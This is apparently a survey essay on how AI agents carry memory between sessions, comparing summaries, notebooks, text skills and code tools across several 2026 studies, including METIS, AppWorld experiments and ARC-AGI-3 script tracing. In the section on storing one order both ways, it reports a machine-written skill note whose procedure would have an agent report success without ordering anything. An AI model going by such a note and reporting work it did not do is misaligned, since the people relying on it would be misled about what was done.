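When summaries left out progress, agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of actions. They tended to stop too early when summaries presented tentative evidence as a settled conclusion. A longer summary might prevent the repeated work, but not necessarily the early stopping.

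### Better models

Zhu and colleagues' results only partly support the view that better models will remove these problems. The researchers asked about the same kinds of facts after 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens of conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with three kinds of memory.

| Model | Whole history in the context | Notebook that the model edits | Latest session plus a summary of earlier ones |
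|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79 | 88 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94 | 87 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 92 | 8 |

Newer models can keep a good notebook, but none of the five models does well with the repeatedly rewritten summary. The summary had a tight word limit and the notebook had none, so they differ in more than format. Even a better model has to leave things out when the limit is too tight, and it can leave out the wrong things.

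Switching to a newer model can make an agent lose more facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost relatively few with this kind of summary, but when Haiku 5.5 took over the summary at session 30, the loss by session 50 was 64 percentage points greater than when Haiku 4.5 kept writing it. Such upgrades are routine, so a lineage can lose many facts without anyone changing its instructions or stored files.

Better instructions for the summarising model can help considerably. Min and colleagues generated three summaries at each of 12 points in past runs and let the agent continue from each one. They ranked the summaries by how many failed or repeated actions followed. A model then compared the best and worst summaries from each point and proposed new instructions. The researchers chose the instructions that worked most reliably on a separate set of tasks.

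With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the new instructions raised the success rate of the model MiniMax-M3 from 71.4 per cent, the best result with existing instructions, to 77.1 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for the full history. The same instructions raised the success rate of another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, from 46.1 to 84.5 per cent, slightly above its 82.7 per cent with the full history. A summary can't contain more information than the history, but it can apparently make the useful part easier to find. This result comes from one model and one benchmark, so it may not hold widely.

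Training can improve summaries too. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that when training rewards a model for summaries that help it finish the task, the model writes longer, more detailed ones and spends less time repeating earlier exploration. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that models tend to summarise too briefly.

### Longer contexts

If the whole history fits in the context, an agent may not need a summary. The table above shows that this now works well for simple facts with the newest models. Zahn and Chana also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered almost perfectly with up to 7,000 facts in its context, which nearly filled its limit of 200,000 tokens.

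A model can have the history in view and still fail to work out some of what follows from it. Zhu and colleagues ran longer tests in which details about the user, such as their current coworking space, changed repeatedly. With the full history, GPT-6 Luna correctly counted the versions of a detail 92 per cent of the time when there were six, but only 6 per cent of the time when there were thirty. A program could keep that count by adding one at each change.

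A long history can also make an agent perform worse. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to imitate their own earlier responses, including the mistakes. Across eight kinds of task, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 with its whole history, 68.8 with summaries and 68.9 when the harness cleared out old turns at intervals. GPT-4o mini scored 64.6, 67.5 and 71.1 in the same three conditions. Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries helped mainly by removing old turns, and that their content mattered less. They tested only small or older models, so the effect may be weaker in current ones.

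According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems usually compact their context well before it fills up, because performance tends to decline as the context grows. A larger context window therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer summaries.

Zahn and Chana add that a longer window only postpones compaction for an agent that keeps working, and that each new session would have to reread the whole history. They put the cost per question at $0.57 with 7,000 facts in the context, and at $0.002 when the one relevant fact is looked up in a database. They advocate the database approach, and cheaper models will reduce both costs, but the cost of rereading still grows with the amount the lineage has stored.

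## The same experience stored as text and as code

Voyager's functions and the summaries described above came from different agents doing different work, so their results can't show which kind of record is better. A fair comparison stores the same experience as code and as text, then gives each version to the same agent. Two 2026 studies did this, and in both, text helped more than code on average. The size of the difference varied widely, though, and the strongest model in either study did better with code on two of three benchmarks.

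### Ninety tasks and two memories

*METIS* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o did 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. In two of the three conditions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, studied GPT-4o's work after each task and wrote a record for later use. In one, it wrote text, which the harness added to GPT-4o's context when it seemed relevant. In the other, it wrote Python functions, which GPT-4o could call as tools. In the third condition, GPT-4o had no memory. GPT-4o could use only records from earlier tasks, as in ordinary use.

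The researchers also ran a more favourable test. They built each memory from all 90 tasks and then had GPT-4o do the same 90 tasks again. The table shows how many it solved.

| Memory | New tasks | Tasks that the memory came from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 (63.3%) | – |
| Text | 66 (73.3%) | 71 (78.9%) |
| Tools | 48 (53.3%) | 68 (75.6%) |

On familiar tasks, the agent with tools did almost as well as the agent with text. On new tasks, it solved 18 fewer than the agent with text and nine fewer than the agent with no memory. With 90 tasks, a gap of 18 is unlikely to arise by chance, but a gap of nine easily could. The experiment is therefore better evidence that text beat these tools than that the tools were worse than no memory.

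The fall from 68 to 48 probably exaggerates how badly the tools transferred. The researchers removed one broken tool by hand before the favourable test but made no such correction in the run on new tasks. On the other hand, AppWorld has several variants of each scenario, so some of the new tasks closely resembled earlier ones, and the tools still didn't help.

Tools took more work to write than text. Sonnet used 4.3 million tokens and 562 rounds of model calls for tools, and 3.3 million tokens and 224 rounds for text. It could write text after little more than one reading of the run, but to write a tool it had to look up documentation, run the function and fix errors.

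Tools also reduced the number of tokens and steps more than text did. On the tasks that GPT-4o solved in all three conditions, it used 2.4 million tokens and 375 steps without memory, 1.5 million and 272 with text, and 1.1 million and 204 with tools. One call to a tool can replace a series of steps that an agent with text still has to work through one by one.

The tools saved 0.4 million more tokens than text on these tasks but took a million more to write. The agent would have to use them on about two and a half times as many tasks to make up the difference. This estimate ignores the different prices of the two models and the tasks that the agent failed with tools but solved with text.

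### Advice and black boxes

*METIS* attributes the difference to how the agent uses the record. Text enters the agent's context in full, so the agent can adapt it, follow part of it or ignore it. Code stored as a tool appears only as a name, a list of inputs and a short description. The agent calls the tool without seeing the code and gets whatever the code produces.

Suppose GPT-4o adds up a user's payments but fetches only the first page of transactions, and Sonnet records the run. A text record would be an instruction to fetch the transactions and add up the amounts. An agent that follows it sees the list, may notice that it stops at exactly 20 entries, and can ask for the next page. If Sonnet stores the run as code instead, the result is a tool that repeats the same steps and returns a total. The total doesn't show that some payments are missing, and every agent that calls the tool gets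 the same kind of wrong answer.

The researchers found that Sonnet often made its records too specific to one task, and sometimes based them on a run that had gone wrong. This happened with both text and code, but it did less damage with text. They also noticed that agents with a tool tended to trust its result, even when it was empty or wrong, and stopped checking the state of the apps, while agents with text routinely checked and recovered. The paper doesn't report how often either problem occurred, so this is a plausible explanation of the scores rather than a measured cause.

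On this view, the important difference is whether the agent reads a record or runs it, whatever language it is in. *METIS* counts a snippet of Python as text if the agent reads it and writes its own version. Voyager's functions don't fit cleanly into either class, because GPT-4 read their code and could also call them.

### Turning a plan into code after repeated use

The researchers then built Metis, a system that starts with text and later converts some of it into code. Its text memory has three kinds of entry. Facts describe the environment, pitfalls describe a mistake, its trigger and its consequence, and plans describe a procedure that several tasks might need. Only plans can become code, because facts and pitfalls contain no procedure to run.

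The conversion works as follows:

1. Before each task, a model selects the stored entries that look useful. Whenever it selects a plan, the harness adds the task to that plan's list, whether or not the agent goes on to solve it.
2. When the list reaches a set length, a second model receives the plan, the wording of the listed tasks and of some earlier ones, and descriptions of the existing tools. It doesn't see what the agent did on those tasks.
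3. This model writes small functions that several tasks could share. At least two differently structured tasks must need each function, and details that vary between tasks become inputs.
4. The harness checks that each function compiles together with any other functions it calls. If one fails, the model gets a single chance to correct it.
5. The harness adds the functions to the library, links them to the plan and starts a new list.

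If three tasks were required, for example, a plan for logging in to an app would become code after the third task for which a model selected it. The model that writes the code doesn't see the agent's actions, which keeps mistakes and one-off details out of the function. This is also why failed tasks can count towards the total. A failed attempt to pay a roommate still shows that users ask for such payments.

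The rule measures how often a plan seems relevant, not whether it works. The final check is also fairly weak. The model can try out its function in a copy of the environment, but the harness requires only that the code compiles, so a function that returns the wrong total could still be accepted. ASPIRE's trial by a fresh agent is stricter.

To see what each part of Metis contributed, the researchers built memories from AppWorld's training tasks with different versions of the system and tested them on a small, separate set of tasks.

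| Version | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens to build the memory (millions) | Tokens used per task (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 56.1 | 0 | 74.4 |
| Text only | 62.3 | 5.0 | 55.6 |
| Code only | 60.2 | 4.9 | 58.7 |
| Both, with code written after every task | 63.2 | 11.6 | 49.9 |
| Both, with code written after repeated use | 66.7 | 7.9 | 54.5 |

Waiting for repeated use before writing code cut the cost of building the memory by about a third. Agents called 56 per cent of the resulting tools at least once, compared with 41 per cent when Metis wrote code after every task. The 3.5-point gain in accuracy is less certain, because on so small a set it is a difference of about two tasks.

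In the experiment with 90 tasks, code alone scored 10 points below no memory and 20 below text. In this one it scored 4 points above no memory and 2 below text, even though Metis still wrote its functions after single tasks. The two experiments used different tasks, but they also differed in how the functions were written. In this one, the model no longer saw what the agent had done, and the harness checked each function before storing it. This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from how Sonnet wrote the tools rather than from storing experience as code.

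The agent also no longer used fewer tokens with code. It used slightly more per task with code alone than with text alone, although it took slightly fewer steps. These averages include tasks that the agent failed, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

Metis solved 60.1 per cent of a larger set of test tasks, compared with 51.8 per cent without memory, 53.6 per cent with ACE's growing list of text entries and 54.8 per cent with SkillX. SkillX stores skills that may include code, but the agent reads this code instead of calling it. The researchers then reshuffled the tasks so that variants of one scenario could appear in both training and testing. SkillX then solved 65.5 per cent and Metis 66.1 per cent. Metis's extra care over what becomes code therefore seems to matter mainly when later tasks differ from earlier ones.

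Calling code took fewer tokens than reading it, even on tasks where both systems succeeded. On 62 tasks that the agent solved under all three conditions, it used an average of 59,600 tokens with Metis, 71,400 with SkillX and 85,200 without memory.

### Whole tasks and subtasks

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared text and code on a larger scale. The Stony Brook University researchers tested 11 models on 417 tasks from AppWorld, 300 from OfficeBench (office documents, email and calendars) and 92 questions from KramaBench (scientific data files).

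They also varied how much work each record covered. One kind of agent did the whole task in a single run and then wrote one skill. Another split the task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each. A text skill was a short procedure with notes on anything surprising, such as an input with an unexpected name. A code skill was a single Python function, with any warnings in comments. Before each task or subtask, the harness retrieved up to five skills by their descriptions, much as Voyager did.

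The table shows the average success rate in per cent over all models and benchmarks.

| What each skill covers | No memory | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole task | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| A subtask | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Skills from whole tasks made agents worse on average, while skills from subtasks made them better. Text did better than code for both kinds of skill. The differences are small, but they held up when the researchers reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order. Text skills from subtasks raised success by 3.8 points in the original run and 3.6 in the rerun, while code skills from subtasks raised it by 2.0 and 2.5 points.

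Splitting a task into subtasks changes both how an agent works and what it records. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues gave subtask skills to agents that worked on whole tasks, using Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Success was 9.9 points higher on average than with the agents' own whole-task skills, and on AppWorld it was 12.4 points higher than with no memory. Subtask skills therefore also help agents that don't split tasks. However, an agent that works in subtasks uses 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens per task.

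Text's advantage over code was less consistent than the effect of splitting tasks. With subtask skills, text scored higher in 22 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark, code scored higher in 10, and one was a tie. One model, Nemotron-Super-120B, accounts for about half of the average gap between text and code. On AppWorld the two formats were nearly equal, at 16.5 per cent for text and 16.4 per cent for code.

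GPT-OSS-120B did far worse when given whole-task functions. It solved 27.3 per cent of AppWorld tasks without memory and 1.0 per cent with these functions, a fall from about 114 tasks to 4. In 69 per cent of tasks, it called one of the retrieved functions and then stopped within two steps. Without memory, it stopped that early in only 0.2 per cent of tasks. This is a measured example of the problem *METIS* describes, where having a tool makes an agent less likely to check. With subtask functions, GPT-OSS-120B almost never stopped so early, perhaps because no single function looked like a complete answer.

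### One order, stored both ways

Feng and colleagues give an example of the same experience stored as text and as code. In an AppWorld task, the agent must order all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon cart that also contains other items. Qwen3-235B did the task and wrote the records.

For the whole task, it wrote a function called `place_weightlifting_benches_order`. The product is an input, so the function could also order headphones, but an agent asked to order headphones is unlikely to guess this from the name or the description. The function also empties the cart and puts the benches back in before it looks for a valid payment card. If every card has expired, it stops with an error and leaves the cart without the other items.

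For the subtasks, Qwen3-235B wrote three functions that apply more widely. They log in, remove unwanted items from the cart and place the order. In simplified form, the login function reads:

```python
def login_and_get_cart(email, password):
    login = apis.amazon.login(username=email, password=password)
    token = login["access_token"]
    return apis.amazon.show_cart(access_token=token)
```

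This function returns only the cart and throws away the access token, which the other two functions need as an input. An agent that could see only the function's description would discover this when it tried to continue, but one that can read the code can copy the line that logs in and keep the token. The text note on logging in includes instructions to store the token for later calls and to log in with a `username`, not an `email`.

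The text notes also have a fault. The last note is described as covering how to place an order for the items in the cart, but its procedure contains only the command that marks the task as complete. An agent that followed it exactly would report success without ordering anything. Qwen3-235B lost something important when writing both the code and the text, and a careful reader could notice the loss in each.

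### Scoring a skill before anyone uses it

Feng and colleagues propose a way to predict which skills will transfer. They assume that a useful skill must closely match some real task and also apply to many tasks. They compute a score from only the skill and a list of N task instructions, using an embedding model to measure the similarity c_j between the skill and each task j.

Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other:

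specificity = Pr[max c_j ≥ cos(t_i, t_k)]

Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread over the tasks:

abstractness = exp(H(softmax(c/τ))) / N

The softmax function turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and a small τ (here 0.1) exaggerates the differences between them. H is the entropy of these weights. Its exponential is the effective number of tasks the skill is relevant to, from 1 if all the weight falls on one task to N if every task has the same weight. The skill's utility is its specificity multiplied by its abstractness.

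Take four tasks, which form six pairs with similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and three invented skills.

| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the weightlifting benches | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Log in to a shopping app | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Finish the job | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

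The login skill has a highest similarity of 0.5, which equals or exceeds the similarity of five of the six pairs, so its specificity is 5/6. Its weights are about 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Their entropy is 1.17, the exponential of that is 3.23, and dividing by four gives 0.81. The skill for ordering benches matches one task very well and is of little use for the rest. The instruction to finish the job is equally relevant to every task only because it isn't very similar to any of them.

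In the experiments, subtask skills had higher utility than whole-task skills in almost every comparison, and text had higher utility than code in all of them. Agents also succeeded more often when they retrieved skills with higher scores. Among agents that worked in subtasks, success rose from 22.8 per cent in the group of tasks with the lowest scores to 31.0 per cent in the group with the highest. Some of this rise could reflect differences between the benchmarks, since KramaBench had both the highest scores for retrieved skills and the highest success rates.

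A further experiment avoids that problem. The researchers split each library at its median score and ran the same tasks with only the upper or the lower half. The upper half gave better results in all six comparisons. The gain was 5.2 points for whole-task skills on AppWorld but only 0.9 points for subtask skills on AppWorld and on KramaBench. The score seems useful for removing weak skills from a poor library, but less useful for improving a good one.

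It also has a built-in limit, because the researchers calculate it from a skill's description. A broken function with a good description scores as well as a working one, so discarding the token would not lower the score of the login function above.

How often agents retrieve a skill is a poor guide to its value. They retrieved code at least as often as text in five of six comparisons, although code helped less. The results on abstraction fit those of *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), which compared several kinds of memory on six coding benchmarks with GPT-5 mini. The kind it calls insights scored higher on average than the others, which included records of whole runs.

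### How far text's advantage extends

GPT-4o, the acting agent in the experiment with 90 tasks, was already an old model when the researchers used it. Feng and colleagues tested a much stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. With subtask skills, its success rates in per cent were:

| Benchmark | No memory | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 68.3 | 72.4 | 77.5 |
| OfficeBench | 47.3 | 46.0 | 48.7 |
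| KramaBench | 75.2 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

Code beat text by about 21 tasks out of 417 on AppWorld but by only 8 out of 300 on OfficeBench. The OfficeBench difference could well be chance, as could text's lead on KramaBench. Bad code hurt even a strong model like Gemini, whose success on AppWorld fell from 68.1 to 52.3 per cent with its own whole-task functions. With whole-task text, it fell to 58.0 per cent.

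Feng and colleagues regard the reversal as particular to Gemini, because a model's success without memory didn't predict whether it would do better with code or text (correlation 0.23, p = 0.47). This is weak evidence against a trend, because Gemini was the only one of the eleven models to solve more than 27.3 per cent of AppWorld tasks without memory. Strong models may write better functions, or they may judge better when to use them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because each model used skills it had written itself.

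The way the harness presents code may also matter. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the agent saw the full function with a warning to treat it as a reference, write its own code and not call the function blindly, though it could still call it. In the other study, GPT-4o saw only a description of each tool. Readable code trailed text by 1.4 points for subtasks and 2.9 for whole tasks, while hidden code trailed by 20. This is consistent with the main danger being calling code unseen, though the two studies differ in many other ways. It can't be the whole explanation, because code still did slightly worse than text when agents could read it. The warning also wasn't enough for GPT-OSS-120B.

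In robotics, stored code can help an agent far more than stored text. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave newer models skills for simulated robot tasks. Each skill combined written guidance with programs that the agent could adapt, such as one that turns a depth image into a three-dimensional map. Given a skill from the same task with different starting positions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at its first attempt 67.5 per cent of the time. With only the written part, it succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent with no skill. Adding the code also reduced the average time for all four models tested. An agent told in writing to measure the table's height still has to work out how, and the code saves it that work.

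This result doesn't directly contradict the other studies. Xie and colleagues compared text with text plus code, and their agents repeated the same task the skill came from, a setting where code also did well in the *METIS* experiment. When they gave agents a complete skill from a different task, first-attempt success rose from 30 to 44 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol but fell from 60 to 56 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Both models finished faster, and Opus 5's average time fell from 77 minutes to 43.5.

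Good code can also help across many situations. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026), 14 models played NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, with 78 functions for things like exploring and fighting. The functions nearly tripled the models' average progress, from 0.69 to 1.98 per cent of the game, and cut the cost of an episode from $4.35 to $0.59. People wrote these functions, so the experiment shows what a good library can do but doesn't test what agents can learn to write. It also didn't compare the functions with text.

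Its design does offer a remedy for unchecked tools, because a function stops and returns control to the model when something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health. Cupiał and colleagues also tested agents that could choose between the functions and single actions. These agents made almost as much progress, 1.88 per cent, at $1.36 per episode. They generally coped better when the researchers removed some of the functions, which suggests that they depended less on their predecessors having anticipated every situation.

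### Differences within prose

How an agent writes its text can matter as much as whether it stores text or code. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of prose based on the same earlier runs. One was a cleaned-up account of the runs. The other was a SKILL.md file with no scripts, which set out when to use the skill, the steps to follow, common failures and how to check the result. The agents then repeated the same tasks, so the comparison tests how well they used the records, not transfer to new tasks.

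Over 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9 per cent of the time with the skill, 55.9 per cent with the account and 59.1 per cent with neither. The skill's 6-point lead over the account is probably real (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4 points), but its lead over having no record could be due to chance. Agents ran out of time 10.6 per cent of the time with the account and 4.4 per cent with the skill, apparently because the account contained so many false starts and details.

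Jiang and colleagues read the transcripts with the help of a model and found that the skill mainly helped by giving the agent a reliable order of work. It did this in 65.7 per cent of cases and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5 per cent. They also found a drawback to the freedom that text allows. In 10.0 per cent of the runs with a skill, the main problem was that the agent ignored the guidance or applied it where it didn't fit.

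The quality of the original experience made a larger difference. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4 per cent of the time without a skill, 75.5 per cent with one based on five successful runs, and 51.6 per cent with one based on five failures. A skill based on three successes and two failures gave 78.1 per cent if the model that wrote it was told which runs had failed, but 58.7 per cent if it wasn't.

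Feng and colleagues had their agents write skills whether or not they had solved the task, and between 75 and 83 per cent of the skills came from failed tasks. A note about a failed attempt may still contain a true fact about how an app works, whereas a function that repeats the attempt may be useless. Part of text's advantage may therefore be that it more often remains useful when the agent has failed. Unlike Voyager, the agents in both studies that compared text with code also kept records from failed runs.

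## Following an agent's files from one task to the next

The comparisons of text and code mostly measured how many tasks an agent solved, which doesn't show what became of each record. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) of Amazon Web Services followed each file an agent left through the tasks that came after it. The agent could leave both scripts and notes, and it decided what to keep. It almost never ran an old script on a new task, although it could have copied every script exactly.

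### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a set of puzzle games that test how efficiently a player learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

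The 25 public games have 183 levels in total. When the agent clears a level, its score rises and the next level loads. The action names stay the same, but the layout, the objects and the way to win all change, so Wu and colleagues treat each level as a separate task.

An agent can clear a level with a wrong theory of the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions. Its theory was that a click teleported its character, and this error did no harm on that level. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

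The agent's harness follows a design from Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*. It works in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the location of a log file, but not the current board.
2. The model writes and runs scripts that read the log, works out what is happening, and saves a plan of its next moves.
3. The harness makes these moves one at a time and adds each move and the resulting board to the log. If the score changes, it discards the rest of the plan.
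4. When no moves are left, the harness calls the model again.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* includes the code for one of these calls. Each call creates a new agent, so a series of agents plays each game, and each one knows about earlier calls only from files. The agents write the scripts and notes themselves, while ordinary software writes the log, which records everything and can reach 24.9 megabytes, far too long to read in full.

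The scoring also affects what the agent keeps. The score for a level is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number that a fairly efficient first-time human player needed. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so the agent can reread the log and rewrite its scripts as often as it likes without losing points.

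### What happened to the scripts

Wu and colleagues studied seven runs, which included 689 level changes. The agents wrote 4,907 scripts, and the researchers could match 4,786 of them to the level that was open at the time. For the 2,319 scripts that an agent wrote before a level change, they looked for four outcomes:

- **Reuse by reference:** a later script imports the old one or runs part of it.
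- **Reuse by copying:** a later script contains an identical copy of one of its functions.
- **Rewriting:** the agent writes a new version of the script.
- **Abandonment:** none of these happens.

Agents abandoned 1,726 of these scripts (74 per cent) and rewrote 523 (23 per cent). They reused the other 70 without rewriting them. The table shows how the runs differed.

| Run | Model | Levels cleared | Scripts written | Scripts abandoned after a level change (%) | Functions dropped in a rewrite (%) |
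|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 116 | 898 | 88 | 38 |
| R2 | Claude Opus 5 | 181 | 675 | 73 | 62 |
| R3 | Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 680 | 60 | 61 |
| R4 | Claude Opus 5 | 183 | 734 | 74 | 56 |
| R5 | Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 1,274 | 84 | 73 |
| R6 | Qwen3.8-27B | 36 | 477 | 93 | 74 |
| R7 | Qwen3.8-27B | 34 | 169 | 100 | 52 |

The 74 per cent figure probably overstates how much knowledge the agents threw away. Many scripts presumably answered one question about the log, such as where a piece had moved, and had no further use. The researchers also judged reuse from the contents of the files, so they would miss cases where an agent read an old script and wrote different code based on the same idea.

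Reuse by reference is easier to count. Scripts imported or ran other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of these references (5 per cent) linked scripts from different levels. Functions were copied between levels more often, in 72 of 562 cases (13 per cent). In R4's scripts for the game sk48, all 19 references stayed within a level, while all 15 copies went from one level to another.

Most scripts were not fit to be used as libraries. Of the 273 that other scripts referred to, 263 ran code as soon as they loaded, and 229 had at least five fixed numbers in that code. For example, R4's simulator for level 5 of the game sp80 begins by setting the board to 19 rows and 19 columns. Four other scripts imported it during that level. Level 6 has a different board, so loading the simulator there would have set up the wrong one.

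When agents rewrote a script, they tended to keep the general rules and replace the details of the level. In the game su15, the level 6 simulator has five functions copied unchanged from the level 5 simulator, which contain rules of the game, and four new ones for the disc that the player moves, the pieces on the board, the units that chase the player and the condition for winning. The percentages of dropped functions in the table are less direct evidence of this pattern. They must include rewrites within a level, because R7 has a percentage even though it rewrote nothing after a level change.

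These agents could copy behaviour exactly by reusing code, but they mostly did this within a level. Between levels they wrote the behaviour out again, and how accurately they reproduced it depended on whether the model could tell a rule of the game from a fact about one level. A model that condenses a notes file has to make the same kind of judgement.

### When agents do reuse code

Earlier systems also reused little of what they stored. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two systems meant to build libraries for mathematics. LEGO-Prover had stored more than 20,000 lemmas (small proved results), but in the published logs of its solutions, only one appeared word for word in a second solution. TroVE, which stored Python functions, successfully reused a function only three times in 3,201 questions. Both systems had seemed more accurate with a library,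 but the researchers traced most of the gain to other causes, such as repeated attempts.

Robotics agents can reuse stored code much more widely. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 worked through a long series of simulated robot tasks. In the first half of the hardest set, its programs imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times. One skill picked up a bowl too wide for the gripper by pinching its rim, and 66 later programs imported it. About half of Opus 5's programs for this set used skills from a different simulator. The skills that carried over were general routines for gripping and moving, not solutions to whole tasks.

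The difference probably has at least two causes. Most robot tasks involve gripping something, whereas the designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately change what each level requires. The robot harness also collected skills from the best program after every task and gave them to the next agent. Wu and colleagues' agent had only a folder, and its instructions described only the interface, so their results may not apply to an agent that had to maintain a skill library.

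Even the robot agents imported only 16 to 21 per cent of a lineage's skill files in their final programs. DeepSeek-v4-flash imported library code in only 34 per cent of its programs for one set of tasks, yet the library raised its success there by 18 percentage points. The programs that copied most from the inherited notes did worse than those that copied nothing, so the model seems to have benefited from inherited code without running it, by learning from what it read and writing its own.

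### What happened to the notes

In all seven runs, the notes only grew. In R4 they reached 1,357 kilobytes across the 25 games. When an agent corrected a claim, it added the correction and left the old claim in place.

The notes for R4's game wa30 first describe the player as two cells wide. A later section, headed as a key correction, changes the width to one cell. Eighty actions later, a section headed as a major revision changes it back to two cells, which was correct. Both descriptions remain in the file, 65 lines apart, and neither is marked as withdrawn.

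This is untidy, but deleting the first description when the agent "corrected" it would have removed the true one. The old claims also give researchers a dated history of what the agent believed. But a later agent may read the claim and miss the correction, or read both and follow the wrong one. The second mistake is realistic, because *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 cases in which new information makes a memory out of date, found that a model can recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to act on the newer information.

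Agents also organized their notes differently. The three Opus 5 runs kept one file per game and put 93 to 98 per cent of the text under headings for particular levels. Opus 4.7 used a separate file for each level, and the Qwen agents mostly sorted notes by turn. With level headings, a later agent can at least see where a claim comes from. The headings also let an agent start a new section at each level without deciding which old claims still hold.

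Errors in other written records do get corrected, at least when they are easy to find. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, studied the instruction files for coding agents in 3,346 open-source projects. Someone eventually corrected 61 per cent of the stated file locations that a code change had made wrong, usually as part of the same change. But of 184 rules about which parts of a program may depend on which, the code already broke 33 on the day they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken.

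If nobody corrects such a file, an agent may trust it over the evidence. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one agent rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file. Deleting old entries on a schedule isn't a safe remedy. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) argues that an old or unused instruction is obsolete only if the reason behind it no longer holds, but many records don't include that reason.

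### One belief in both records

Wu and colleagues use the game m0r0 to compare what happened to the same belief in scripts and in notes. The player has to bring together two markers whose horizontal controls are mirrored. The action that brings them together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5 and together again on level 6. In all three Opus 5 runs, the agent learned which direction worked on level 4, mistook it for a rule of the game and carried it into level 5, where it was wrong.

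Checking the level 4 log couldn't have exposed this mistake, because the belief was true there. Rewriting the script didn't remove it either. An agent drops what it recognises as specific to one level, but these agents had classed the direction as a general rule.

In R2 and R3, the agent then changed the form of its script. In outline, the change was from the first version to the second:

```python
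POLARITY = 1                  # fixed: right on level 4, wrong on level 5
def solve(board): ...

def solve(polarity, board):   # supplied afresh each time
    ...
```

The second function takes the direction as a parameter, a value that the caller must supply. On level 6, agents in both runs tried the two possible values and found the correct one within a few actions. The agent in R4 used a fixed value instead. It corrected that value on level 5, but the new value was wrong on level 6, so the agent had to change it back.

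The notes in all three runs list the direction as a fact under each level's heading, and the level 5 notes describe the reversal as a correction. None of the notes include an instruction to test the direction at the start of every level.

Wu and colleagues conclude that scripts allow a kind of repair that notes don't. This seems too strong, since a note could include the sentence "The direction may change; test it first." A required parameter adds enforcement, because the function won't run until the caller supplies a value, whereas an agent can overlook a sentence in a note. The evidence for the repair also comes from only two runs of one game.

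In R6, one of the Qwen runs, the agent made its simulator for a maze game called tu93 less flexible from one level to the next. The level 2 simulator takes the length of a step as a parameter, which defaults to 2. When the agent rewrote the simulator for level 3, it replaced this function with a table of fixed moves, such as two cells up or two cells down. The new version no longer recorded that the length of a step might vary. Even the old version offered less protection than the scripts for m0r0, because a caller who forgot the parameter would get the default of 2 without an error.

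A rewrite can thus turn a specific fact into a general procedure, or the reverse. R6's scripts contain almost one fixed number per line.

### An earlier agent with only prose

Before these seven runs, Wu and colleagues had built an agent that kept its memory entirely in prose. It repeatedly summarised its history, which reduced 2,416 memory entries to 106, and retrieved parts of the summaries for later prompts. The agent also inferred from a bar on the screen that the player had a limited number of moves, filed this under a heading for confirmed mechanics, and treated it as fact from then on.

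Other experiments with repeated summaries have also shown this loss of detail. The heading caused a different problem by presenting a guess as an established fact without new evidence. If the agent had written the limit into a simulator, it could have replayed the recorded moves and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. Wu and colleagues took this as a reason to let later agents keep most of their knowledge in scripts.

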